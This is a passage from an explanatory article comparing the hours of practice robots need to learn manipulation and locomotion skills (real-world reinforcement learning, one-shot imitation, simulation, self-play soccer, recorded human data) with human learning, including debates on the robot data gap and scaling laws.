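Four robots shared the attempts with T-shirts and shorts, so the practice would have taken a day or less if all four had worked without a break. People judged the results but made no corrections during practice, either on this task or on the one where the robot had to keep the collar up. Box assembly needed more human help, with a person ready to step in during 360 of the 960 attempts in each round. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, then rose in the second.

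In the collar experiment, the shirt lay flat in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it with the collar underneath. Practice almost eliminated this mistake without any new demonstrations. But the robot could already fold a shirt, roughly, before it practiced. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their method explores very little and relies on small random variations and people's corrections to find new solutions. That works when the first policy already does something sensible, but it would be a poor way to discover a skill that nobody had demonstrated.

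The gains from a few hundred attempts depend on the training method as well as on what the policy knew beforehand. Amin and colleagues gave the same T-shirt and shorts data to two established reinforcement learning methods, and neither improved much on the policy from before practice.

### One demonstration and no practice

*Semantics-to-Contact* criticises HIL-SERL and its successors for making the robot learn a whole task by reinforcement learning, without separating its stages. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025), Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues at Imperial College London separate the stages, and their robot doesn't practise. They taught one arm 1,000 tasks from a single demonstration each. The demonstrations took 17 hours in total, about a minute per task.

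Every task has two phases. In the alignment phase, the gripper moves to the right position relative to an object, for example with a plug in front of a socket, and its route doesn't matter much. In the interaction phase, it pushes the plug in, and the exact movement is important. The demonstrator recorded only the interaction, starting with the gripper already in place.

To carry out a task, the robot uses the wording of the instruction to find demonstrations of the same kind of action, such as opening a bottle, and selects the one whose object has the most similar shape and position. It then estimates how the object in front of it is shifted or turned relative to the one in the demonstration, works out where the gripper should start, and moves it there. Finally, it repeats the recorded movement without checking whether anything has gone wrong. Di Palo and Johns (2023), in *On the Effectiveness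 of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation*, had described the same sequence as deciding what to do with an object, where to do it and how.

The robot succeeded in 78.25 percent of trials with objects from the demonstrations, placed in new positions among other items. On 100 further tasks with unfamiliar objects, its success rate was 68 percent. The rate was above 80 percent for wiping, stirring, placing and grasping, where small errors do little harm. In a smaller comparison, the method did better with three demonstrations per task than every alternative did with 50. Other large robot systems have used around 175 to 250 demonstrations per task.

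Dreczkowski and colleagues count the same action on a different object as a new task, so unzipping a particular pink handbag is one task. Their 1,000 tasks involve 402 objects and 534 combinations of a movement with a type of object, which belong to 31 broad skills such as opening, inserting and folding. Each task is a single interaction with one arm. Making tea would take a chain of these tasks and a separate planner.

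The study also doesn't show that the robot gets better with experience. The robot can't notice a mistake while replaying a movement, so it often failed at tasks that depend on how a material responds. For instance, it often failed to put a book into a backpack, because the book has to lift the flap on the way in and every flap bends differently. Other mistakes happened before the interaction began, such as when the robot sometimes overlooked a kettle's spout and approached the kettle from the wrong side. About two-thirds of failures came from picking out the object, choosing the demonstration or estimating the position. Better vision software should therefore help, but Dreczkowski and colleagues expect that an ordinary imitation policy would overtake their method if it had enough demonstrations, because it can combine what it learns from different tasks.

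In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) aim to let a robot learn quickly from a few demonstrations and still react as it works. Their system uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to work out what several demonstrations have in common, and stores the result as a reusable skill with a test for success. The robot checks the effect of each stage before continuing, and keeps notes on failures and how it fixed them. The underlying model doesn't change, so a new skill can't overwrite an old one in the network. The system succeeds in 99.9 percent of trials on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and 92.4 percent on a version with added disturbances. It has not yet shown this reliability on physical robots. Nie and colleagues also found that the model could complete some tasks without teaching, but not reliably enough to save its solutions as skills.

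### How a robot's hours compare with a person's

For some skills, one robot now needs about as much practice as a person might. The most likely examples are whipping a block out of a tower and flipping an object in a pan, because adults can't do these reliably at the first attempt either. Learning one of them in about an hour would be respectable for a person too. The match is plausible, but none of the experiments here timed people learning the same tasks.

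The case is weaker for assembly. An adult who has never handled a memory card would probably seat one within a few tries after seeing it done, while the robot needs an hour and a half with a person watching. Part of the difference is that the adult already knows about pushing things into slots. The robot has to learn this from demonstrations, corrections and its own attempts, and what it learns applies to one card and one kind of slot. Levine's arms made 800,000 attempts, but they learned to pick up objects they had never seen. The drop from years of practice to hours therefore reflects narrower goals as well as better methods.

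RECAP's 33 robot-hours for T-shirts and shorts come on top of tens of thousands of hours of pretraining. The pretraining is of the same order as a seven-year-old's waking life, roughly 30,000 hours at an average of 12 hours a day. The child spent that time on everything from talking to climbing trees, and would still probably need less than 33 hours to learn to fold a T-shirt.

Fast learning of single skills is also weak evidence of how much a robot could learn in a lifetime. The twelve skills in the HIL-SERL experiments took just under 24 hours of practice in total, about two hours each. At that rate, a robot could learn more than 200,000 skills in the waking hours of a human lifetime. But each policy was trained separately, starting from the same general-purpose vision network and a new set of demonstrations. Learning to fit a memory card therefore did not shorten the practice for a solid-state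 drive, whereas a person who had learned one would already know most of what the other requires.

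## Practice in simulation

Simulation removes most of what slows practice on a real arm. Simulated fingers don't wear out, a fall breaks nothing, and the computer can instantly put an object back where it started. But the policy learns the simulator's physics, which never quite match the real world's.

### Thousands of robots on one chip

A physics simulator stores the position and speed of every part of a robot, works out the forces on each part, and uses them to calculate where everything will be a few thousandths of a second later. Then it repeats the process. A simple scene can run faster than real time, and a computer can run many copies of it at once.

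Vsim, a company in Cambridge, England, has its humanoid robot Freddo run simulations while moving. According to The AZB's *British Startup Trains Robot Freddo to Learn Skills in Minutes*, Freddo's onboard computer examines about 20,000 possible combinations of events, looking roughly one second ahead. If each covers a full second, they total over five hours of simulated time. The company also uses simulation for training, and says Freddo learned within minutes to walk across an office and take a plastic bottle from someone's hand.

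Rudin and colleagues trained simulated four-legged robots quickly in large part by running both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. Earlier systems usually ran the simulation on a computer's main processor and trained the network on a graphics processor. Moving the large amounts of data between the two can take up to 50 times as long as the graphics processor's own work. Rudin and colleagues' policy for rough ground trained in under 20 minutes, compared with 12 to 120 hours for earlier ones, and their policy for flat ground trained in under four minutes. On rough ground, the 4,096 simulated robots together gathered experience nearly 2,500 times as fast as one real robot could.

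Having so many robots also made it easy to adjust the difficulty. Each robot started on an easy patch of ground, such as stairs with 5-centimetre steps. If it walked off the far edge, it moved up a level, and if it covered less than half the distance required, it moved down. After a third of the training, the policy could cross slopes and go down stairs, but it needed more practice at climbing stairs and crossing obstacles. After two-thirds of the training, robots had reached the hardest level of every kind of terrain.

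### Varying the physics

Nobody can measure every property of a robot and its surroundings exactly. If a policy is trained in simulation with only one friction value, it may come to depend on that value, and the robot may then slip on a real floor. Roboticists call this loss of performance on a physical robot the reality gap.

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which changes the simulator's settings between attempts so that the policy has to cope with a range of them. If the range is wide enough, the real world may fall inside it. Rudin and colleagues varied the friction of the ground, added errors to the sensor readings and shoved the robots every ten seconds. For a robot that handles objects, researchers also vary the objects' size and mass and the delay between a command and the movement. When a network has to interpret camera images, they vary the lighting, colours and camera angles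 so that it can't rely on the look of computer-generated pictures.

Practising under varied conditions takes longer, partly because noisy sensor readings make it hard for the policy to infer what is happening. Many researchers therefore train two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives exact information that only the simulator has, while the student receives noisy readings like those of a real robot and learns to choose the same actions as the teacher. Normally the student starts practising after the teacher has finished, without reusing the teacher's experience.

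In *Learn to Teach*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained the teacher and student at the same time. At every step of the teacher's practice, the simulator provides the exact situation and a noisy version of it, so the student can learn without any attempts of its own. In simulated tests, the student did about as well as students trained in the usual way. If a student would otherwise need as much practice as its teacher, the method halves the total. Georgia Tech (2026) reports that a two-legged humanoid trained by Wu's team walked across sand, soggy grass and gravel, and up slopes and stairs.

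### Thirteen thousand years with a cube

OpenAI's robot hand is an early example of practice on a scale that no person could match. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used ordinary software to work out which faces to turn. The difficult part was handling the cube, because the policy had to learn to turn the faces with five fingers without dropping it. The policy earned points for bringing the cube closer to the required position, with a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube.

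Engineers usually choose the ranges for domain randomisation by hand, but Akkaya and colleagues automated this. Practice began with a single set of values based on measurements of the real hand. From time to time, the system fixed one setting at the edge of its current range and counted how often the policy succeeded. The range grew if the policy did well and shrank if it did badly. By the end, the simulated cube measured from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across and weighed from 36 to 158 grams, while gravity varied from about 60 to 140 percent of normal.

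No single way of moving suits such different conditions, so the policy had a short-term memory that let it adjust as it went along. In simulation, it needed about 5.6 seconds to flip the cube the first time and about 4 seconds after some practice. When the researchers wiped its memory partway through a trial, it slowed down and then recovered. They also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, and it was right more than 80 percent of the time.

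Training took several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines with 32 processor cores each. The system accumulated roughly 13,000 years of experience, or 114 million hours, which is about 244 waking lifetimes. If training took six months, the system gathered 26,000 years of practice per year, slightly less than one year for each of its 29,440 cores. Each core would then have simulated the hand at about real-time speed, and the large total would have come from using so many cores.

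Akkaya and colleagues then tested the best policy ten times on the real hand. Each time, the hand had to apply the same scramble to a solved cube, which is as difficult as solving a scrambled one. The scramble required 43 moves, including 26 turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. With sensors inside the cube to measure the angles of its faces, the hand completed at least half of the moves in six trials and all of them in two. With cameras alone, it got halfway in two trials and never finished.

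### A century of soccer

S1, a robot foundation model from the American robotics company Skild AI, can attempt unfamiliar tasks after seeing them demonstrated. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes how S1 then learned soccer in a simulator by playing against recent versions of itself, with scoring as the only objective. As S1 improved, so did its opponents, and it learned to dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle without separate rewards for these skills. The company says the training totaled 140 years of simulated play.

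Before these matches began, Skild AI had pretrained S1 on videos of people, recordings from sensor gloves, simulation and teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years of Simulated* (2026) reports that S1 was also drilled in kicking and in dribbling at different speeds and in different directions. Each drill had its own reward and a human movement as a reference. It isn't clear how this training fits with Skild AI's remark that S1 could barely walk during its first few simulated months. The drills may have taught separate movements that failed in a match, or the 140 years may include some of the earlier training.

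Skild AI transferred the policy to a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, and says the robot can play against people and other robots. The evidence is video, without match scores or success rates, and every figure comes from the company. Humanoids Daily notes that Skild AI has not disclosed how long the training took, how many matches ran in parallel, how much computing it used or how the transfer worked. The training could have been short, since 4,096 players practising at real-time speed would accumulate 140 years of practice in under two weeks.

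Booster Robotics (2026) reports that another soccer-playing humanoid, which the company makes, succeeded with about 90 percent of its kicks from positions near the front of the field. The robot's policies had trained entirely in simulation and needed no further practice on the real machine. The study appeared in the journal *Science Robotics*, so it is better evidence than a company video, but it measures kicking and can't confirm that S1 plays a good match.

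Skild AI hopes that self-play will take robots beyond human ability, because a model that only copies people is limited by what they can do. The main precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But Go can be simulated exactly, while a soccer robot in simulation has to practise with an approximation of its legs, the pitch and the ball. More simulated matches may teach it to exploit errors in the simulation.

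### What a simulated year contains

Simulated practice runs 24 hours a day, so S1's 140 years come to 1.2 million hours. A person would need about 210 years, or more than two and a half lifetimes, to play that much soccer, even playing every waking hour. Someone who played ten hours a week for twenty years would play for about 10,400 hours, less than a hundredth of S1's total. If S1 plays worse than that person, as seems likely, it has learned far less from each hour.

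The Rubik's-cube hand is an even more extreme example. If a move took ten seconds, 13,000 years would contain about 40 billion moves. Friction, gravity and the size of the cube varied between attempts, sometimes beyond anything a person ever meets, but the task stayed the same, and training rewarded only what helped the hand turn the cube. A year of a child's life includes cutting up food, riding a bicycle, getting dressed and arguing about whose turn it is, and what the child learns in one of these situations often helps in another.

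Rudin and colleagues point out that, even within one task, a policy can gather too much experience between updates, at which point the samples become repetitive and add nothing useful. They also found that, for the same total number of steps, very small groups of robots produced slightly worse policies than larger ones. Their explanation is that one robot's successive steps are very similar, so the samples are less varied when fewer robots each take more steps.

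The 13,000 years also includes practice with versions of the system that Akkaya and colleagues later improved, so it is not a good estimate of how much practice the cube required. They kept changing the simulator, the training method and the network during those months, and when they redesigned the network, they copied the old policy's abilities into the new one. Someone starting again with the finished method might need much less practice. Even so, the total is about 140,000 times the walking robot's 819 hours, and wasted practice probably explains only a small part of the difference.

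### Why gymnastics is easier than folding a shirt

The AZB quotes Vsim co-founder Kier Storey as saying robots do reasonably well at things people find very difficult, such as gymnastics, but struggle with the fine hand movements people find easy. Much of the difference comes from physical contact.

A walking robot always has the same body, so engineers can model it carefully once and use the model for every skill. Its feet are hard and usually touch the ground in only a few places. If a foot lands a centimetre away from where the simulator predicted, the robot can often correct the error with its next step. During a somersault, the robot spends part of the time in the air, where its movement depends mainly on its mass, its speed and how it moves its limbs. Simulators calculate this well. Landing is harder to simulate, but the contact is brief and both surfaces are stiff.

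Fingers often touch an object in several places at once. Whether the object slips depends on the friction and pressure at each point, so a small error can make a firm grip fail. Objects also vary from task to task, and their weight and surface may be unknown. If an object is soft, the simulator has to predict its shape too. A shirt can crumple in many ways, and cutting an onion creates new objects with new surfaces. The AZB reports that highly deformable materials and cutting remain difficult to model accurately.

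Even a rigid toy can be hard to simulate. A Rubik's cube has 26 visible pieces that press and rub against each other, and one misaligned face can stop another from turning. When Akkaya and colleagues first modelled the pieces as perfect cubes, the simulated puzzle jammed far too easily, so they cut the edges back by about 1.4 millimetres. They still thought it impossible to model the real puzzle accurately, and relied on randomisation to cover the remaining differences.

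Simulating contact also takes a lot of computing time. To reduce this, Rudin and colleagues checked for collisions only at the robot's feet, shanks, knees and base. Their simulator ran about twice as fast by the end of training, partly because the robots had spread out and fell over less often. A robot hand that handles cloth has to keep touching it, even as its skill improves.

### How much performance is lost

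Akkaya and colleagues measured the reality gap with a simpler task than the Rubik's cube. The hand had to turn a solid block to one required position after another, up to 50, without dropping it. They also measured how accurately a separate vision network estimated which way the Rubik's cube was facing.

| What they tested | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a block, ranges chosen by hand, 14 days of training | 42.5 successes | 2.7 successes |
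| Turning a block, ranges widened automatically, 14 days of training | 40.5 successes | 13.3 successes |
| Turning a block, ranges widened automatically, longer and larger training run | 46.7 successes | 32.0 successes |
| Judging the cube's orientation, no randomised images | 4° error | 129° error |
| Judging the cube's orientation, randomised images | 6.5° error | 7.8° error |

The two policies that trained for 14 days did almost equally well in simulation, but one was about five times as successful on the real hand. A high simulated score is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy will work in reality. Similarly, the vision network trained without randomised images was more accurate in simulation than the one trained with them, but almost useless in the real world. The policies' real-world averages for the block come from only ten trials each, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but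 the overall pattern is clear.

Changing the real robot can reopen the gap between it and the simulation. In OpenAI's earlier work, a policy averaged 18.8 successes with the block. After Akkaya and colleagues modified the hand and its surroundings, the same policy averaged 4.0. A person who puts on gloves also becomes clumsier, but soon adjusts. The later cube policy could adjust to some extent. It kept turning faces when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied some of its fingers together, although they didn't measure how much worse it became.

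Walking policies also lose some performance on real robots. In simulation, the robot trained by Rudin and colleagues almost always climbed 20-centimetre steps at a commanded speed of 0.75 metres per second. The real robot mapped the ground with a laser scanner, and errors in the map made it less reliable, especially at high speed, so the researchers limited it to 0.6 metres per second. It could still climb stairs and cross obstacles, but they give no real-world success rate to compare with the hand's. They say they aimed to show how fast training could be, and that an earlier, slower teacher-student method had produced a much more robust policy.

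### Correcting the simulator

Engineers can reduce the gap by making the simulator more like the robot. Rudin and colleagues used a robot with springs in its joints. The effects of springs are hard to calculate, so they used a neural network to predict the force each motor would produce. ASAP, a method from Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia, aims to match the simulated physics to the real robot's for athletic whole-body movements. CMU Robotics Institute's *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility* describes humanoids that reproduce signature moves once associated only with people. These moves are demanding, but they mostly involve the robot's own body, which engineers can measure repeatedly.

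Another approach does most of the training in simulation and the rest on the real robot. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), one robot protects a humanoid while it practises, detects its failures and resets it. The system adapts the policy from simulation by adjusting a single learned variable that describes how the body responds, which takes far less practice than retraining the whole network. The researchers used this system to make a humanoid's walking speed more precise.

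Learned world models, like the small one DayDreamer built from its own experience, could replace much of the hand-written physics. Some predict by generating the next frames of a video. Companies now train much larger models than DayDreamer's, such as Nvidia's Cosmos, which is meant to help robots predict how their surroundings will change. Learned models are attractive for handling soft things because nobody has to write equations for a wet sponge if a model can learn from recordings how sponges behave.

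But a model trained on recordings is limited by what they capture. Video doesn't directly show how hard a hand is squeezing, and good data on skilled handling are scarce. The training data may also include thousands of successful grasps and very few that failed by a millimetre. The model could then generate a convincing video of a robot lifting a cup that would have slipped in reality, and a policy that practised on such videos would learn a bad grip. *Physical AI* distinguishes the quality of a model's predictions from their usefulness for decisions, which seems right, because a video can look realistic and still get a crucial contact wrong.

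Errors also build up over time, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose a model makes 50 predictions a second, each has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, and a mistake never corrects itself. The model would get through one second without a mistake 95 percent of the time, but through a minute only 5 percent. *Physical AI* lists reliable prediction of long and complex processes among the unsolved problems of world models. A robot can limit these errors by predicting only a second or so ahead and then looking again, but that helps less with practising a whole task, such as filling a bottle, carrying it to another room and pouring out the water.

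## Learning from recorded human and robot data

A recording of a real hand folding a shirt contains none of a simulator's errors, because the cloth and friction are real. But an hour of recording usually takes at least an hour of a person's time.

### Ways to record a skill

Data from teleoperation comes closest to the robot's later work, since the robot itself carries out the task while a computer logs its camera images and joint positions. But collecting it is slow, partly because the operator feels little of what the gripper touches. *Physical AI* reports that 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to record the 76,000 attempts in DROID, an academic dataset. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* credits much of the recent growth in robot learning to two inventions that made recording easy. One is ALOHA, in which a person moves a pair of small arms and another pair copies them. A mobile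 kit with all four arms costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single research arm used to.

The other invention, UMI, is a hand-held gripper that costs a few hundred dollars and records demonstrations without a robot. Three people used it to record 1,400 demonstrations in 30 places with 12 hours of labour in total, or about half a minute per demonstration. Its fingers match the robot's, so the movements transfer directly to the robot, although the robot's arm may not reach everywhere a person's can.

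Recording first-person video requires only a head-mounted camera. In the EgoMimic study, an hour of recording yielded about 1,400 demonstrations, ten times as many as an hour of teleoperation. But video doesn't capture forces or motor commands, and software has to translate the movements of a five-fingered hand into movements a robot's gripper can make.

### From recordings to a policy

A policy learns to imitate these recordings by predicting, at each moment, the movements the person made next. In many current models, one network interprets the images and the written instruction, and another turns random numbers, in several steps, into a short sequence of movements.

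Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a robot foundation model that the company pretrained on 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and other workplaces. The company's computers could process 6.85 years of recordings per day of training. At that speed, a model takes about eight days to process as many hours of recordings as a person spends awake in a lifetime, not counting the time people take to record them.

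Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a task. In April 2026, Generalist reported that its next model, GEN-1, needed only about an hour of robot data per task. All its pretraining data came from people using inexpensive wearable devices, so in that hour the model had to learn to control a robot as well as to do the task. By the company's own figures, GEN-1 succeeded 99 percent of the time at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, compared with 50 percent for GEN-0 and 2 percent for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. GEN-1 also used new training methods, including reinforcement learning, so the extra data may explain only part of the improvement.

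A Toyota Research Institute study based on blind trials gives a more modest estimate. *Physical AI* reports that a pretrained policy needed a third to a fifth as much data on a new task as a policy trained on that task alone. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy's results were mixed.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that can copy a task from one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, which it keeps in a 30-second memory as it works. It succeeded in 59 percent of trials across ten simple tasks. Ten small updates to the network, using five minutes of demonstrations per task, raised the average to 83 percent. The model can also open jars and take money out of a wallet. The Imperial College robot that learned a thousand tasks replayed its recordings blindly, whereas GEN-1.5 reacts as it goes and sometimes recovers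 from mistakes.

The ten updates changed the network's parameters by less than 0.15 percent, so the model must have learned most of what it needed during pretraining. The five minutes therefore measure only how quickly it adapts.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Even the largest robot datasets are tiny compared with those used to train chatbots. Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text and view the images used to train a current vision-language model. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he gives the same figure for the text alone.

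Goldberg doesn't state a reading rate, and for the conversion he refers to a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. Ordinary assumptions give a similar answer:

10 trillion words ÷ 200 words a minute = 50 billion minutes, or about 95,000 years

That estimate assumes reading day and night. Someone who read for 16 hours a day would need 143,000 years, and a child who heard a million words a month would need over 800,000 years to hear the same number of words. The estimate is only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

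The largest teleoperation dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, which many robots and operators had recorded in less than a year. At that pace, he writes, a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years to collect.

This conclusion is much weaker than the comparison of sizes, because the pace of recording can change. If 100,000 people each recorded eight hours a day, they would produce 100,000 years of data in about three years. That would be very expensive, but the obstacles are money and organisation.

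It is also unclear whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Goldberg thinks it needs more, because physical skills are more complex. A child learns to use their hands well with far less data, though with a brain that evolution has prepared for this kind of learning. Many robot policies also start from a vision-language model, so they already get some benefit from those 100,000 years of reading.

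### Datasets measured in lifetimes

Robot datasets have grown quickly. Karl Pertsch, a researcher at Berkeley and Stanford, recalls in Davison's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* that the largest used in research around 2023 held a few tens of hours. He helped organise Open X-Embodiment, which pooled about 2,000 hours from 21 institutions. Scale AI, a data company, told Davison it had collected more than 100,000 hours in 2025. Goldberg reports that package-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years.

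The table converts years into hours at 24 hours a day.

| Recordings | Hours | Waking lifetimes | Childhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 2,000 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Goldberg's largest teleoperation dataset | 8,800 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Scale AI, 2025 | 100,000 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ambi Robotics | 193,000 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| GEN-0, November 2025 | 270,000 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | 500,000 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
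| All of YouTube, as Goldberg estimates it | 307 million | 660 | 2,900 |
| Goldberg's text and images | 876 million | 1,900 | 8,300 |

GEN-1's dataset is the first in the table to exceed a waking lifetime. Generalist gave no new total in its August 2026 announcement. In late 2025 the company was adding over 10,000 hours of data a week, and at that rate it would have had about 670,000 hours by August.

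Half a million hours is 57 years, which would shrink Goldberg's gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750. But Goldberg was counting recordings of robots that included motor commands, while GEN-1's hours come from people. YouTube is far larger than any of these datasets and has many videos of people cooking and folding laundry, but Goldberg considers it unreliable for training because software can't recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional video.

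### More data or more engineering

In May 2025, Goldberg moderated a debate at a robotics conference in Atlanta on whether data would be enough. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents the arguments and came out on the same day as Goldberg's estimate.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for data-driven robotics, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Rus said that physical models work well in controlled settings but fail outside them, and that nobody can derive laundry folding from first principles. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of other tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers once had to program. Both pointed out that people built sailing ships and engines long before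 they understood the science behind them.

Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended the use of models. Billard argued that robotics differs from language because real data are scarce and tasks vary endlessly, so scaling up without underlying structure could produce brittle systems. Kaelbling worried about systems that work and then suddenly fail, which is unacceptable where someone could get hurt. Park said the physics of motion and force supplies knowledge that data alone can't fully capture. Animesh Garg proposed combining models with learning from data. He described robots that learned only from raw data and struggled with unusual cases that a physical model could anticipate.

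Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to come from data eventually, but doubts that investors will wait. He proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful at narrow jobs, so that customers pay for them and they collect data while they work. Ambi's sorters combine learning with conventional motion planning. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. Goldberg has a financial interest in this approach, but it addresses the cost of recording data, which people who argue for relying on data often leave out.

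The disagreement is therefore mainly about what should come first. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, whose early experiment at Google collected 800,000 grasps, favors learning. Yet he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he watches for the date when working robots start improving from their own experience, and that giving them a narrower job would bring it sooner. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* predicts that data will solve robotics, but that human demonstrations will eventually run out and robots will have to collect their own data.

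### What more data buys

If performance improves predictably with data, engineers can estimate how much they need. Generalist fits the error in predicting a task's next movements, after fine-tuning, with a power law:

L(D) = (D_c ÷ D)^α

D is the amount of pretraining data, L is the error, and D_c and α are constants estimated from experiments. Every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same proportion. If α were 0.1, a doubling would cut the error by about 7 percent, and halving the error would take roughly 1,000 times as much data. If α were 0.5, halving the error would take only four times as much data. Half a million hours could be close to sufficient or far too little, depending on α.

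Scaling laws for language models usually include a constant for the error that no amount of data removes. Generalist's formula has no such constant, so it implies that the error would approach zero with unlimited data. That can't be exactly right. Two people may fold the same shirt differently, and nobody can predict every movement, so the curve should flatten at some point. The formula also holds only for large enough models. Generalist found that models with a billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with six or seven billion kept improving.

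A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will do its task better. *Physical AI* cites a study in which the policy version with the lowest error did significantly worse at the task than the most successful version. Generalist also tested real robots in blind comparisons and found that more pretraining raised their success rates. Those tests are better evidence that pretraining helps than the error curve is.

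The most consistent finding is that more varied training data helps more than a larger amount of similar data. In one study that *Physical AI* describes, policies learned single tasks from recordings made with hand-held grippers. Their success in new places and with new objects followed a rough power law in the number of places and objects seen in training, while more demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. Using this finding, four people collected enough data in an afternoon to train policies for two tasks that succeeded about 90 percent of the time in unfamiliar places. Similarly, for walking, training on more kinds of simulated robot helped a policy control an unfamiliar one much more than extra practice on the same robots did. Another study found that, for handling objects, varying the camera position and the arrangement of the objects helped most.

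Generalist also concludes that data quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published comparison is weak evidence for this. The company trained models on eight datasets but did not report their sizes. On dexterous tasks, the best and worst prediction errors differed by less than 5 percent, and the dataset with the worst error ranked second on the company's other measure.

All these curves are based on few physical trials. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. Both steep and shallow curves can fit five or six such points. *Physical AI* cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers that found power laws in robot learning generally, but the analysis averages over very different tasks and measures, so it doesn't show how much data a particular skill requires.

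Precise work may run into a different limit. A simulation study found that the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate follows this formula:

log(demonstrations) = m ÷ (tolerance − limit) + n

The tolerance is how far off a movement can be and still succeed, the limit is the finest precision the system can achieve, and m and n are fitted constants. With made-up constants and a limit of 1 millimetre, a task might need 100 demonstrations at a tolerance of 3 millimetres, 1,000 at 2 millimetres, and 100,000 at 1.5 millimetres. If a better sensor lowered the limit to 0.5 millimetres, the task with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres would need only 1,000. In the study, adding a wrist camera lowered the limit. For fine handling, better sensing of what the hand is doing could therefore help more than years of additional recordings.

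### The missing sense of touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that touch is the most important missing sense. Brooks has built robots for decades and now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots. He points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had spent generations working out how to record and transmit them for people. That work had already established which parts of the signal matter, and nobody has done the same for touch. He concludes that simply filming hands collects the wrong data.

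Brooks's best evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after the researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks also doubts that robots should learn a policy that converts current sensor readings directly into movements, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

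The videos show that touch makes handling objects much easier, although the woman did light the match without feeling in her fingertips. She could still sense forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had learned to light matches with all her senses intact. A robot that learns from video has never had touch or force sensing to help it learn.

GEN-1's results are a more direct challenge. It packed phones into cases 100 times in a row, which requires more precision than folding towels. Generalist says its wearable devices capture faster and more fluid movements than teleoperation, which has delays and poor force feedback. People using the devices can feel what they are doing, so their sense of touch shapes the recorded movements even when touch isn't recorded. Such recordings may be enough for many factory tasks, but they are less likely to be enough when a robot has to notice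 an unexpected slip that its cameras can't see.

Recordings of touch exist. RH20T, a dataset from Hao-Shu Fang's team, has over 110,000 robot sequences with force, sound and touch data from tasks such as plugging in cables and cutting vegetables. Rus's group measures fingertip pressure while volunteers cook. Tedrake, who argued for data in Atlanta, also said robots need force and touch sensors. Brooks is right that the field has no standard way to record touch, but this looks like a reason to collect better data, and much of the opposing side agrees.

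### Substitutes for robot data

In the essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine argues that simulation, human video and hand-held grippers can supplement a robot's own experience but can't replace it. Each substitute is useful only where it resembles that experience, and engineers have to design the resemblance. As models become more capable, they get better at distinguishing substitute data from real robot data, so less of what they learn from the substitute carries over to the robot. Engineers can hide the differences, for example by masking the human hand in a video, but this also removes information that would make the model more capable.

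One reader of Levine's essay objected that tennis players learn most of their skills in drills and need only some real matches, so the useful question is how much real data a robot needs. Another reader pointed out that a robot hand with fingers resembles a human hand more than it resembles a gripper. For such a robot, recordings of people might be a closer match than recordings of other robots.

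The evidence so far supports substitutes for robot data more than Levine's argument would suggest. In EgoMimic, adding an hour of human recordings improved the policy more than adding an hour of robot recordings, though the researchers had built the robot to resemble a person and used the same sensors on both. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data after training on half a million hours of human data. GEN-1.5 could copy some tasks from a simulated demonstration, although its pretraining included no simulation.

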